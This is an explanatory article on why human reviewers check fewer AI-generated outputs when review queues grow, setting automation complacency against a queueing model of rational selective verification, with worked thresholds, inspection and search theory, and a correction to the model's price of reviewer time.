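# Why reviewers check fewer AI outputs when queues are long

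## Review queues and two explanations for unchecked AI outputs

A review queue is a list of finished work waiting for a person's approval. Many organisations now use such queues for AI outputs. For example, a support agent reads a drafted reply before it goes to the customer, and an engineer reads generated code before it is added to the product. The approval step is meant to catch errors in AI outputs, which it does only when the reviewer examines the output. When outputs arrive faster than people can examine them, some reviewers start approving work they have barely read.

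The usual explanation for unchecked AI outputs is psychological. People come to trust a machine that is mostly right, so they stop checking. In a queueing model from May 2026, each minute spent checking one output delays every output behind it by a minute, so a careful reviewer with a long queue may have good reason to check only the outputs that look risky. These two explanations call for different fixes.

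### A queue of code changes

Software teams have left the best records of this. An engineer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a "pull request". A colleague, often a more senior one, reads it, comments on it, and then approves it or sends it back. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this arrangement used to work by luck. Reading code was faster than writing it, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues produced. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, removed that advantage because they produce a thousand lines in seconds, while people read no faster than before.

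He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. By April 2026, the monthly volume of changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. The average reviewer therefore handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

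The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three changes a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. AI review tools took over part of the work, covering about 19% of changes at the start and 84% at the end. The company did not undo changes more often than before, so this rather coarse measure shows no harm from the reduction in human review.

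Review has also slowed at other firms. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). In the August 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which covers 718 firms, Chen and Stratton find that coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but brought no statistically significant rise in finished output. Review took longer at these firms, and reviewers wrote more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review time also rose as developers took up AI, while the share of changes that received any written human comment fell. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) likewise finds that large gains in writing code shrink before release because of human bottlenecks. When reviewers are overloaded,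 changes can wait longer, get less checking, or both.

Reviewers describe both explanations. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with the volume of review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before AI-assisted coding and 19% said less often. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who had not. The most likely reason is that overloaded developers are more inclined to use AI.

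### Why waiting times climb so steeply

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes a review queue with five terms. If a senior engineer needs 30 minutes, on average, to handle a code change, her *capacity* is two changes per hour of review time. The *arrival rate* is the number of changes that reach her per hour. *Utilisation*, written ρ, is the share of her capacity that the arriving work takes up, so one change an hour puts her at 50%. The *backlog*, n, is the number of changes she is working on or has waiting at a given moment, and the *waiting time* is how long a change sits before she starts on it.

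One might expect waits to grow in step with utilisation. They grow much faster, because the average wait depends on the factor ρ/(1−ρ), and the bottom of that fraction shrinks towards zero as the reviewer gets busier. In the simplest textbook case, the wait is this factor multiplied by the average handling time:

| Changes arriving per hour | Utilisation (ρ) | ρ/(1−ρ) | Average wait before review starts |
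| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 1.6 | 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 1.9 | 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

Between the second row and the third, arrivals go up by less than a fifth and the wait nearly quintuples. (The simple case assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and handling times that vary a good deal around their average. If every change took exactly 30 minutes the waits would be half as long. If a few changes took far longer than the rest, the waits would be longer than in the table. The steep climb is there either way.)

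The reason is that work arrives in clumps, and a reviewer can clear a clump only during slack, the time that new work doesn't fill. Suppose a reviewer works forty hours a week and receives four extra hours of work. At 50% utilisation, she has twenty spare hours a week and clears the extra work in a day. At 95%, she has two spare hours a week, so the extra work takes two weeks to clear, and more clumps will probably arrive in the meantime.

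Small changes in care have large effects on waiting times for the same reason. If the engineer at 80% utilisation spends 33 minutes on each change instead of 30 to be more thorough, her utilisation rises to 88% and the average wait goes from two hours to about four. If she spends 27 minutes instead, the wait drops to about 70 minutes. A shorter check can therefore look attractive even to a diligent, attentive reviewer.

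At 100% and above, there is no steady average, and the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the volume of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Beyond that, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a weaker review. The doubled load that He and colleagues measured shows how quickly a team can reach that limit. Any reviewer already using more than half of the available review time could not have taken on twice as many changes at the old pace. That reviewer had to spend less time on each change, take time from other work, or let the queue grow.

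Capacity is the time people give to review, which is usually far less than a working week. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported 6 to 10 hours. For an engineer with eight review hours a week, a wait of 9.5 review hours lasts more than a calendar week. A team's average can also hide one person's overload. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that workloads are often uneven enough to leave some team members with excessive queues. A team that runs at a comfortable 70% may therefore still have one senior engineer at 95%, and the hardest changes may all go to her.

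The same arithmetic applies outside software. Naito's examples are patent examination, court filings and peer review of scientific papers, where anyone may submit and the institution has little control over volume. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

### Two reasons to skip a check

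Imagine that the engineer approves a change after ten seconds, and that it contains a bug.

The first explanation is that the engineer trusted the machine too much or had stopped paying attention to it. Researchers who study how people use automation have two terms for this. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less often than some standard or optimum requires, so that failures go unnoticed. *Automation bias* means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the advice leaves out. Generated text may encourage both. Naito points out that people tend to believe text that reads easily, and that generative models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. This explanation implies that the engineer would have checked the output if she had judged the risk properly.

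In the second explanation, her judgement is still sound. She glanced at the change, thought it was probably fine, and considered how much delay a proper check would cause. A ten-minute check delays nobody when the queue is empty, but with a backlog of nineteen it holds up eighteen other changes by ten minutes each, or three hours in total. If the change looks only slightly risky, that may be too long a delay to justify the check, so she lets through a change she would have checked on a quiet afternoon.

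A reviewer's *perceived risk* is the probability she assigns, after a quick look, to the output containing an error. The *price of reviewer time* is the loss caused by delaying the tasks in the queue for one more unit of checking time. Under *selective verification*, she checks an output only if its perceived risk exceeds a *review threshold*, which rises in proportion to that price, and passes the rest unchecked. This policy can be the best available use of her time and can still let bugs into the product. An error that gets past review for any reason is an *escaped error*, and repairing it later is *rework*.

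The interviews by Newman and colleagues contain some evidence for both explanations. Some developers suspected that colleagues trusted AI too much and submitted code they did not understand. Reviewers also felt pressure to go faster, and their reasons included the volume of work and the wish to unblock other people, which is very close to the queueing explanation. Other pressures fit neither explanation well. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another mentioned a need to merge three changes a week.

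### Where the queueing explanation comes from

Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo set out the second explanation in *Queue & AI* (May 2026), a mathematical model of a team that handles AI-drafted work. In the model, reviewing a draft takes time, errors that escape review come back as rework, and both use the team's limited attention. As congestion makes reviewer time more valuable, the threshold for checking a draft rises. More drafts then pass unchecked, and the rest get shorter checks.

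Bartolucci and Vivo present this as a "queueing-based interpretation of under-verification". They argue that the same behaviour can appear in a model whose reviewer has no bias. They are not trying to refute the psychological research, and they regard their result as consistent with the earlier observation that complacency gets worse under load. They are most worried about workplaces where busy periods are also risky, such as the end of a financial quarter, when unusual cases pile up. There the threshold would rise just as more of the outputs deserved a close look. The argument is theoretical. The numerical examples are illustrations, and they leave measuring a real queue to later work.

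Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run services and production, had examined the tradeoff between accuracy and congestion well before generative AI. In some models of diagnostic services, for instance, one more test for one patient lengthens the wait for the others. Researchers had also been studying since the 1960s how to divide limited checking effort among many items in factory inspection.

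### Why the difference matters

A review log looks much the same whether the reviewer trusted the output or was saving time for the next one. It records an approval, a time and perhaps the absence of a comment, but not the reviewer's reason, so whoever runs the queue will have trouble telling the two apart from the log.

Suppose the manager assumes the reviewers are complacent and trains them by showing them errors the AI has made, reminding them that fluent output can be wrong, and telling them to read everything. This addresses the cause if the reviewers trusted the AI too much. But if they were rationing their time, they already knew the outputs could be wrong. Those who follow the instruction will add minutes to every check, and the example of the 33-minute review suggests that this will lengthen the waits. Reviewers will soon be under pressure to skip checks again, probably more than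 before.

The opposite mistake is to assume that reviewers skip checks because of their workload, and so to add reviewers or cut the number of outputs that need approval. Either step lowers utilisation, so time spent on one check takes less away from other work. Reviewers who had been rationing their time should then start checking outputs they used to approve unchecked. Reviewers who skip checks because they believe the machine is right have no such reason to change, and may just finish earlier.

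Both explanations can apply to the same reviewer. A long queue gives her a reason to skip the safer-looking outputs, and if nothing visibly goes wrong for a few months, she may come to trust the AI more than its record warrants. More review capacity would then remove her original reason for skipping outputs but leave the habit in place.

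## Deciding whether one output is worth checking

A reviewer who is saving time for the rest of her queue has to decide which outputs to check and how long to spend on each. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for this by finding the checking time that minimizes the combined loss from delay and undetected errors.

The reviewer first takes a quick look at the request and the draft. Routine requests are usually safer than novel ones, and vague citations, missing calculations or a mismatch with the source material are reasons for suspicion. She bases her perceived risk, π, on these clues. The rule assumes that π is accurate, but real reviewers may misjudge the risk.

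### The rule

Suppose she checks the output for r hours. The expected cost is

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The term θr is the cost of delay, where r is the number of hours spent checking and θ is the price of an hour of reviewer time. θ depends on the state of the queue, but a reviewer dealing with a single output can treat it as fixed. The term Kπe^(−κr) is the expected loss from an escaped error, where K is the loss if an error gets through. The probability that one gets through is π without checking, and r hours of checking reduce it to πe^(−κr), where κ is review effectiveness.

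The exponential follows from assuming that if the output contains an error the reviewer hasn't found yet, she is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier minute. With κ at 2 per hour, each 21 minutes or so of checking halves the remaining risk.

Each extra minute therefore costs the same as the last but removes less risk. She should continue until one more minute is no longer worth its price. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives that point:

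θ = κKπe^(−κr)

The left side is the hourly cost of further checking, and the right side is the rate at which further checking reduces the expected loss. At the very start, when r is zero, the right side equals κKπ. If that is already less than θ, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should pass the output unchecked. The two sides are equal at the start when π is at the review threshold:

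π* = θ/(κK)

For any output above the threshold, solving the same equation for r gives the best checking time:

r* = (1/κ) ln(π/π*)

The threshold doubles when θ doubles, because a minute worth twice as much has to prevent twice as much loss. It falls as κ rises, because each minute then removes more risk, and it falls as K rises, because each error caught prevents more loss. K can vary widely within one document. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of text with an amount of 1,250.00 that software misreads as 12,500.00. If the wrong amount does a hundred times as much damage, the threshold for checking amounts should be a hundredth of the threshold for text.

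### One output at two prices

Bartolucci and Vivo plot the rule for K = 10 and κ = 2. If time is measured in hours and one unit of loss is £100, an escaped error costs £1,000. At θ = 1, an hour of checking causes £100 of delay, and the threshold is 1/(2 × 10), or 0.05.

An unchecked output with a perceived risk of 0.30 has an expected loss of £300. The first minute of checking removes about 3% of the risk, which is worth about £10, and costs £1.67 in delay, so the reviewer should clearly start. The best checking time is about 54 minutes. By then the delay has cost £90 and the expected loss has fallen to £50, for a total of £140.

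Now suppose the queue gets longer and θ rises to 4. The threshold rises to 0.20, and the best checking time for the same output drops to about 12 minutes. The total cost is then £281, slightly less than the £300 she stood to lose by approving the output unread. If she still spent 54 minutes on it, the delay alone would cost £358. She would have checked an output with a risk of 0.10 for about 21 minutes at θ = 1, but now she doesn't check it at all.

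| Perceived risk (π) | Checking time at θ = 1 | Remaining risk | Checking time at θ = 4 | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | none | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 21 minutes | 0.05 | none | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 54 minutes | 0.05 | 12 minutes | 0.20 |

Doubling a reviewer's effectiveness with a better tool does not halve her workload, because some checks that were not worth making before now are. Suppose θ is 1 and the tool doubles κ to 4, which halves the threshold to 0.025. The reviewer now spends 37 minutes instead of 54 on the output with a risk of 0.30. She still spends 21 minutes on the output at 0.10, but leaves half as much risk behind. She also spends about 7 minutes on an output at 0.04, which she used to pass unchecked.

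### Every checked output ends at the same risk

In the table, both of the outputs that the reviewer checks at θ = 1 end with a remaining risk of 0.05, although one started three times as risky as the other. This follows from the stopping condition. She stops when κK times the remaining risk equals θ, so the remaining risk at that point is θ/(κK), which is the threshold π*. An output below the threshold keeps the risk it came with. Either way the remaining risk is the smaller of π and π*, written min(π, π*), and the average of min(π, π*) over all outputs is the proportion that go out with an error. (Dividing this by the average of π gives the share of all errors that escape.)

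With a higher threshold, the reviewer therefore misses more errors, because she checks fewer outputs and stops sooner on those she does check. Suppose 100 outputs arrive, of which 60 have an error risk of 0.02, 30 a risk of 0.10 and 10 a risk of 0.30. On average, 7.2 contain an error. At θ = 1, the reviewer spends about 19 hours checking and misses 3.2 errors. At θ = 4, she spends about 2 hours and misses 6.2. Half of the three additional missed errors are in outputs she no longer checks, and the rest are in the ten riskiest, which she still checks but for only 12 minutes each.

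A manager who tracked only the share of outputs reviewed would see it fall from 40% to 10% but would not see that the checks had also become weaker. Weaker checks might explain why written comments fell proportionally more than reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied, though AI tools may have already made the comments that reviewers would have written.

The reviewer in this example is still making the best choice the circumstances allow. Keeping to the old checking times at θ = 4 would take about 17 more hours and cause £6,900 of extra delay, to prevent three errors costing £3,000 in total.

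Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches the same result for a worker who checks AI drafts, with every cost in minutes, and draws a surprising conclusion from it. As long as drafts are risky enough to check, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but no cleaner. In the example above, if a better model cut the risk of the worst outputs from 0.30 to 0.15, the reviewer at θ = 1 would check them for 33 minutes instead of 54 and would still leave a risk of 0.05. Fewer errors would escape only once the risk fell below the threshold. (This holds θ fixed. In a real queue the time she saved would also make the others wait less, which would lower θ.)

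Lijo also subtracts the time needed to repair an error from the time lost if it escapes, since someone has to repair it in either case. If an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it escapes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. An estimate of K should likewise count only the extra loss from finding the error late.

The remaining risk is exactly equal across drafts only if detection follows the exponential curve and the reviewer fixes her checking time in advance and uses all of it. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, Lijo calculates escape rates of 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% for drafts with initial risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, so the riskiest drafts end up slightly cleaner than the rest.

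### Checks of a fixed length

Many checks cannot be cut short. A reviewer who reruns a calculation or works through a compliance checklist either does the whole thing or skips it. Suppose such a check takes time t and catches a share d of errors. It costs θt and saves dKπ on average, so it is worth doing when

π > θt/(dK)

With K still at 10, a half-hour check that catches 60% of errors is worth doing only if the risk of error exceeds 0.083 at θ = 1, or 0.33 at θ = 4. The output with a risk of 0.30 therefore goes unchecked in the busy queue, although a reviewer who could choose her checking time would spend 12 minutes on it. Those 12 minutes would catch more errors per minute than the full half-hour check, because the early part of a check finds the most.

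Here, a rise in θ reduces the number of checks without changing the quality of each one, so a manager can learn more from the share of outputs reviewed than if reviewers could stop early. Checked outputs also no longer end at the same risk, because each keeps a fraction 1−d of the risk it started with.

When the check is perfect, d is 1 and the threshold is the cost of checking divided by the damage. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives this condition for readers deciding whether to verify a paper or trust it. Those readers can also ignore the paper, which is better than verifying it if the chance that it is right is low enough. Similarly, a reviewer can often send back a very poor draft without reading it closely, but the basic rule leaves out this option.

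Lonkar describes imperfect checks differently, with every reviewed field ending at the same leftover probability of error, however safe it was before. Review is then worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds that leftover probability plus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. Reviewing a very safe field can make it more likely to be wrong. This could happen if reviewers sometimes change correct figures, which Lonkar recommends recording separately.

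Lijo tested this decision by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt set the time for looking up each line at 3 minutes and the loss from each missed error at 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When told that 2% of drafts were wrong, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. It checked some lines but not others in only 4% of the 120 reviews, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the errors Lijo had planted. The model switched from checking nothing to checking everything at about the error rate given by the fixed-length rule, but it was doing arithmetic with numbers from its own prompt, so this is weak evidence about how people decide.

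### Errors that review cannot catch

Some errors survive any amount of reading. If the AI misunderstood what a customer wanted, for example, a reviewer who sees only the finished code may have no way to notice. Bartolucci and Vivo let a share p∞ of errors be of this kind. Checking then works only on the rest, and the threshold becomes

π* = θ/(κK(1−p∞))

If a quarter of the errors are impossible to catch in review, the threshold at θ = 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.067, and the output with a risk of 0.30 gets 45 minutes of checking instead of 54. Its remaining risk is then 0.125, of which 0.05 comes from errors that more checking could still catch and 0.075 from errors that it couldn't. More errors escape even though the right response is to check slightly less, so a high escape rate is poor evidence that reviewers should have spent longer.

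### Earlier work on inspection and search

Bartolucci and Vivo connect their rule to research on factory inspection. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop asked where along a production line a manufacturer should inspect parts, and what share to inspect at each point. They proved that the cheapest plan is always to inspect either all of the parts or none of them at each point. In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968), Trippi describes this result as "zero or 100% inspection" and adds that it should relieve production managers, who commonly inspected everything anyway.

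This is because costs in the model are proportional to the number of parts. If inspecting one part saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the next, which is just as likely to be defective. The fixed-length rule applies the same logic to outputs that differ. The reviewer sorts them into groups by risk after a quick look, and should then check all or none of each group.

The formula for checking time comes from earlier work on searching for submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) recounts how the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group developed search theory during the Second World War. Koopman (1957), the last of three papers on the theory, treats its basic problem of how to divide a limited amount of searching among places where the target might be. With exponential detection, the searcher starts in the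 most likely place and stays until the chance that the target is there and still undetected has fallen to the level of the next most likely place. She then divides her effort so that the two chances fall together. Lijo credits Koopman with the result that every place searched ends with the same chance of a miss, which is equivalent to every checked output ending at π*. A naval searcher has a fixed total of effort to spend, whereas the reviewer faces a price for each hour.

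*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) assumes that an inspector searches at random and derives the best working speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors.

It is doubtful that people search like that. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered exponential detection fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for some others. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students look for faults on circuit boards. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans. A reviewer who reads a document from top to bottom, once or twice, is closer to the fixed-length rule than to the logarithmic formula. As θ rises, she would drop the second reading and later the first, with little change in between.

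## Working out what reviewer time costs the rest of the queue

The checking rule needs a value for θ, the price of reviewer time. So far the model has taken that value as given, but in a real team it depends on the queue. To calculate θ, Bartolucci and Vivo first work out how long outputs wait on average, then how much that wait grows if each output takes slightly more of the reviewer's time.

### The average wait

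Let λ be the number of outputs that arrive per hour, τ the average human time each one takes, including rework, and C the hours of attention the team supplies per clock hour. Utilisation is then λτ/C. The wait also depends on q, the *second moment* of human time, which is the average of the squared times. A three-hour task therefore adds nine times as much to q as a one-hour task.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait before work on an output starts:

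W = λq / (2C(C − λτ))

The model applies to a single server, so it treats the whole team as one reviewer. It also assumes that outputs arrive independently. Bursts of arrivals make waits longer.

In the lecture notes *The M/G/1 Queue*, Myers derives the formula from what a new arrival finds. For C = 1, a new output waits for the reviewer to finish her current task and then to handle everything already in line. She is busy with probability λτ, and her current task then has q/(2τ) hours left on average, so the first part of the wait is λq/2. The line holds λW outputs on average, and each takes τ hours, so the second part is λτW. The whole wait is therefore W = λq/2 + λτW, and solving for W gives the formula.

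The term q/(2τ) is the average time left on the current job when an output arrives and finds the reviewer busy, and it can be much more than half the average job. Suppose nine outputs in ten take 20 minutes and the tenth takes three hours, because an error escaped and someone had to repair it. The average is 36 minutes, but the long job takes up half of the six hours spent on every ten outputs. An output that arrives while the reviewer is busy is therefore as likely to arrive during the three-hour job, with an average of 90 minutes left, as during a short one, with an average of 10 minutes left. Overall, the average time left is 50 minutes. If every output took exactly 36 minutes, it would be 18 minutes, so the average wait is 2.8 times as long even though the reviewer is no busier.

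Cooper, Niu and Srinivasan (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Renewal-Theory Paradox in Queueing Theory*, trace many odd results about queues to the tendency of arrivals to land in long jobs. They point out that the share of tasks that have to wait equals the utilisation, however much handling times vary. How long those tasks wait does depend on that variation, and the wait can be arbitrarily long even when the server is mostly idle. Low utilisation therefore doesn't guarantee short waits if a few outputs cause very long repairs.

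AI drafting can thus shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue, an effect Bartolucci and Vivo call the *variance wedge*. In their example, a manual task takes about an hour. An AI-drafted task takes half an hour to review and, in 15% of cases, needs rework averaging about 2.3 hours, so the overall average is 0.85 hours. At an arrival rate of 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-drafted work. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI drafting gives the shorter wait, because the manual team is then so close to capacity that the time saved matters more than the added variation.

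### From a longer wait to a price

If each output takes a little more human time, the wait grows at the rate

∂W/∂τ = λ²q / (2C(C − λτ)²)

when q stays fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo multiply this by λ, to add up the extra waiting over all the outputs that arrive in an hour, and by c_w, the cost of keeping one output waiting for an hour. The result is their price of reviewer time:

θ = c_w λ³q / (2C(C − λτ)²)

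The wait is inversely proportional to spare capacity, C − λτ, and the price is inversely proportional to its square. If spare capacity halves while arrivals and q stay the same, the wait doubles and the price quadruples. The price is also proportional to q, so a few more very long repairs can raise the price sharply even if the average task is no longer than before. Finally, the price is proportional to c_w. If a team's outputs can sit overnight without harm, c_w is close to zero, and a long queue is no reason to skip checks.

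This figure is a long-run average, so it is the same at quiet and busy times, but a reviewer who can see her backlog could adjust the threshold as the backlog changes.

### A price that depends on its own effects

The formula for the price needs τ and q, which both depend on how much the reviewers check. How much they check depends in turn on the price, because the price sets the threshold, π* = θ/(κK). The threshold determines how long the reviewers spend on each output and how many errors come back as rework, and these together determine τ and q.

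The model makes this loop exact. Write r for the best checking time for an output, and m for the risk that remains afterwards, which is the smaller of π and π*. Rework has mean μ_R and second moment μ_R2. Then

τ = average of (r + μ_R m)

q = average of (r² + 2μ_R r m + μ_R2 m)

where the averages run over all outputs. A consistent answer is a value of θ that leads, through the threshold and these two averages, back to itself. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

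Bartolucci and Vivo work through an example with C = 1, λ = 0.75, c_w = 0.5, κ = 2 and K = 2. Rework takes 1.5 hours on average, with a second moment of 4. The perceived risks run from about 0.02 to 0.90 and average about 0.40. That is a very high error rate, so the example's thresholds are no guide to what a real team should use.

If reviewers act as if θ were 0.2, they check every output with a risk above 0.05. Each output then takes 0.91 hours on average, and the queue grows until an hour of their time actually costs about 1.3, so they are checking too much. If they act as if θ were 0.6, each output takes 0.59 hours on average and an hour costs only about 0.33, so they are checking too little. The assumed and actual costs are equal at θ = 0.426, which gives a risk threshold of 0.106.

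### Riskier outputs, same number of arrivals

Bartolucci and Vivo then make high-risk outputs more common, which raises the average risk to about 0.69. The price rises to 1.316 and the threshold to 0.329. Outputs still arrive at 0.75 an hour, so the example shows the effect of riskier work, not of more work.

| | Baseline mix | Riskier mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of reviewer time (θ) | 0.426 | 1.316 |
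| Review threshold (π*) | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Mean human time per output (τ) | 0.671 hours | 0.831 hours |
| Checking | 0.53 hours | 0.36 hours |
| Rework | 0.14 hours | 0.47 hours |
| Second moment (q) | 0.995 | 1.770 |
| Utilisation (ρ) | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait (W) | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Outputs passed unchecked | 25% | 10% |
| Outputs with an escaped error | 9% | 32% |

(The paper reports θ, π*, τ, q, ρ and W. The other rows follow from its formulas.)

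The threshold triples, but reviewers pass fewer outputs unchecked because many more outputs now exceed even the higher threshold. The average checking time falls by a third, and the number of escaped errors more than triples.

Very little of that increase comes directly from the riskier mix. If the reviewers had kept the old threshold of 0.106, about 11% of outputs would have gone out with an error, but the average wait would have been 2.8 hours. Raising the threshold cut the wait by about an hour per output, which is worth 0.51 at c_w = 0.5. The extra escaped errors add a loss of 0.42 per output at K = 2. On these numbers the reviewers are right to check less, but only by a small margin, and a modestly higher K would favor keeping the old threshold.

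### More than one possible price

With the riskier mix, the equation for θ has three solutions, at about 1.32, 2.2 and 5.8. At the highest, the threshold would be 1.45, which is above any possible probability, so the reviewers check nothing. Every error comes back as rework, each output takes 1.04 hours of human time, and the average wait is 4.6 hours. Each hour of reviewer time then adds so much waiting for the rest of the queue that no check looks worth making, and this continues because nobody is checking.

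The solution near 2.2 is unstable. If reviewers check slightly more than they would at that solution, the queue shortens, each minute of checking delays the rest of the queue less, and reviewers check still more, until they reach the lowest solution. If they check slightly less, rework builds up and they drift towards checking nothing.

This trap exists because errors in the riskier mix are so common that finding them takes less time than repairing them later. Without checks, human time per output would rise from 0.83 hours to 1.04 in the riskier mix but fall from 0.67 hours to 0.60 in the baseline mix. A team that stopped checking in the baseline mix would see its queue shrink and have time to resume checking, so the baseline has only one solution.

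When there are several stable solutions, Bartolucci and Vivo report the smallest because, they reason, it is the least congested and the one a lightly loaded team would naturally reach. Their model has no rule for how reviewers adjust over time, so it can't be used to predict where any other team would end up. A team coming out of a long backlog, for example, might settle at the worst solution even though a better one is available.

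Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, found the same kind of trap in a model of services such as intensive care units. Staff work faster once the number of customers passes a set level, but customers who get faster service are more likely to come back. If the extra returns outweigh the time saved, the system can have two stable states with an unstable one between them. In one simulation, the number of customers being served or waiting stayed around 24 for some 220 days, then moved to around 40, although the arrival rate had not changed. A random run of arrivals can cause such a move. The model matches a review queue only loosely, because its staff speed up at a fixed threshold and do not weigh each case, but in both systems hurrying leads to returns, which lead to more hurrying. Chan and colleagues advise against speeding up at all in a system like this.

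### More arrivals, same outputs

Bartolucci and Vivo do not vary the arrival rate, λ, in their review example, but their formula can be used to calculate its effect. With the baseline mix, and with τ held at 0.671 and q at 0.995 as if reviewers kept checking exactly as before, raising arrivals by a third, from 0.75 to 1.0 an hour, raises θ from 0.43 to 2.30. The cube of λ multiplies θ by about 2.4, and the loss of spare capacity multiplies it by another 2.3.

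Reviewers who face a higher price will check less, however, and that brings the price back down. Solving the loop again at each arrival rate gives the values after they have adjusted:

| Arrivals per hour | θ before reviewers adjust | θ after they adjust | Threshold after | Utilisation after | Outputs with an escaped error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 50% | 9% |
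| 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 50% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 52% | 22% |

The reviewers spend less time on each output as more outputs arrive. This removes about half of the final delay to the rest of the queue, but it also hides the overload, because utilisation hardly changes when the team takes on a third more work. The average wait rises from 45 minutes to 70, and the share of outputs with an escaped error more than doubles. Anyone who judged the team only by how busy it was would miss both changes.

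Chan and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which hurrying reduces the total load. In their model, adding staff can then improve the service without lowering occupancy, because the staff use the extra capacity to hurry fewer customers.

Bartolucci and Vivo expect θ to rise with load, since congestion makes attention more valuable, but they caution that it need not always do so, because τ and q change along with the threshold. If the mix of outputs stays the same, the smallest solution does rise with arrivals, because more arrivals make reviewer time more valuable at any given threshold. If the mix changes too, reviewer time could be less valuable in a busy week of easy outputs that rarely need rework than in a quiet week of hard ones, because τ could be lower and q much lower.

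### What one longer check costs everyone else

The formula for θ can be tested against an exact result. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, study the total waiting that one task causes for all the others. They start from a formula that Haviv and Ritov published in 1998. With C = 1, a task that takes x hours adds on average

(λx / (2(1 − ρ))) × (λq/(1 − ρ) + x)

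hours to the waits of other tasks. Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by c_w gives the cost of making that task one unit longer:

c_w × (λ²q / (2(1 − ρ)²) + λx/(1 − ρ))

The first term in the bracket equals λW/(1 − ρ). By the time the reviewer starts on an output, an average of λW others have lined up behind it, and all of them will wait longer if she takes longer. Dividing by 1 − ρ adds the outputs that arrive later but before the queue has cleared, which are also delayed. The second term accounts for outputs that arrive while she is working on this one. It grows with x, so the fiftieth minute of a check adds more waiting than the first.

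Bartolucci and Vivo's formula differs from this in two ways. It omits the second term because they hold q fixed when they differentiate, although longer checks also raise q. It also has one λ too many. The derivative ∂W/∂τ already gives the extra wait per output for each extra hour spent per output, which is what the reviewer needs when she decides about a single output. Multiplying by λ turns this into the extra wait per hour of clock time.

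The extra λ makes the threshold depend on the unit of time. Restating the baseline example in eight-hour days, with nothing else changed, raises the threshold from 0.106 to about 0.85. A manager who used daily figures could conclude that almost nothing was worth checking.

The error is smaller when measured in hours. With the baseline values of τ and q, the exact expression gives a price of 0.57 at the start of a task and 0.94 half an hour in, compared with 0.43 in the paper. The exact price still rises steeply with load. With τ and q fixed, the starting price is 0.57 at 0.75 arrivals an hour, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.30 at 1.0. This is a fourfold rise, compared with slightly more than fivefold under the paper's formula. The argument that congestion raises the threshold therefore still holds, but anyone estimating θ for a real queue should use the exact expression.

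## Adjusting the threshold to the current backlog

A reviewer who can see her queue does not have to rely on the long-run average price of her time. Suppose her backlog is n, including the output in front of her. The exact price at the start of a check then depends on the n − 1 outputs that are actually waiting, instead of the average number:

θ(n) = c_w (n − 1)/(1 − ρ)

As before, the price rises while she works.

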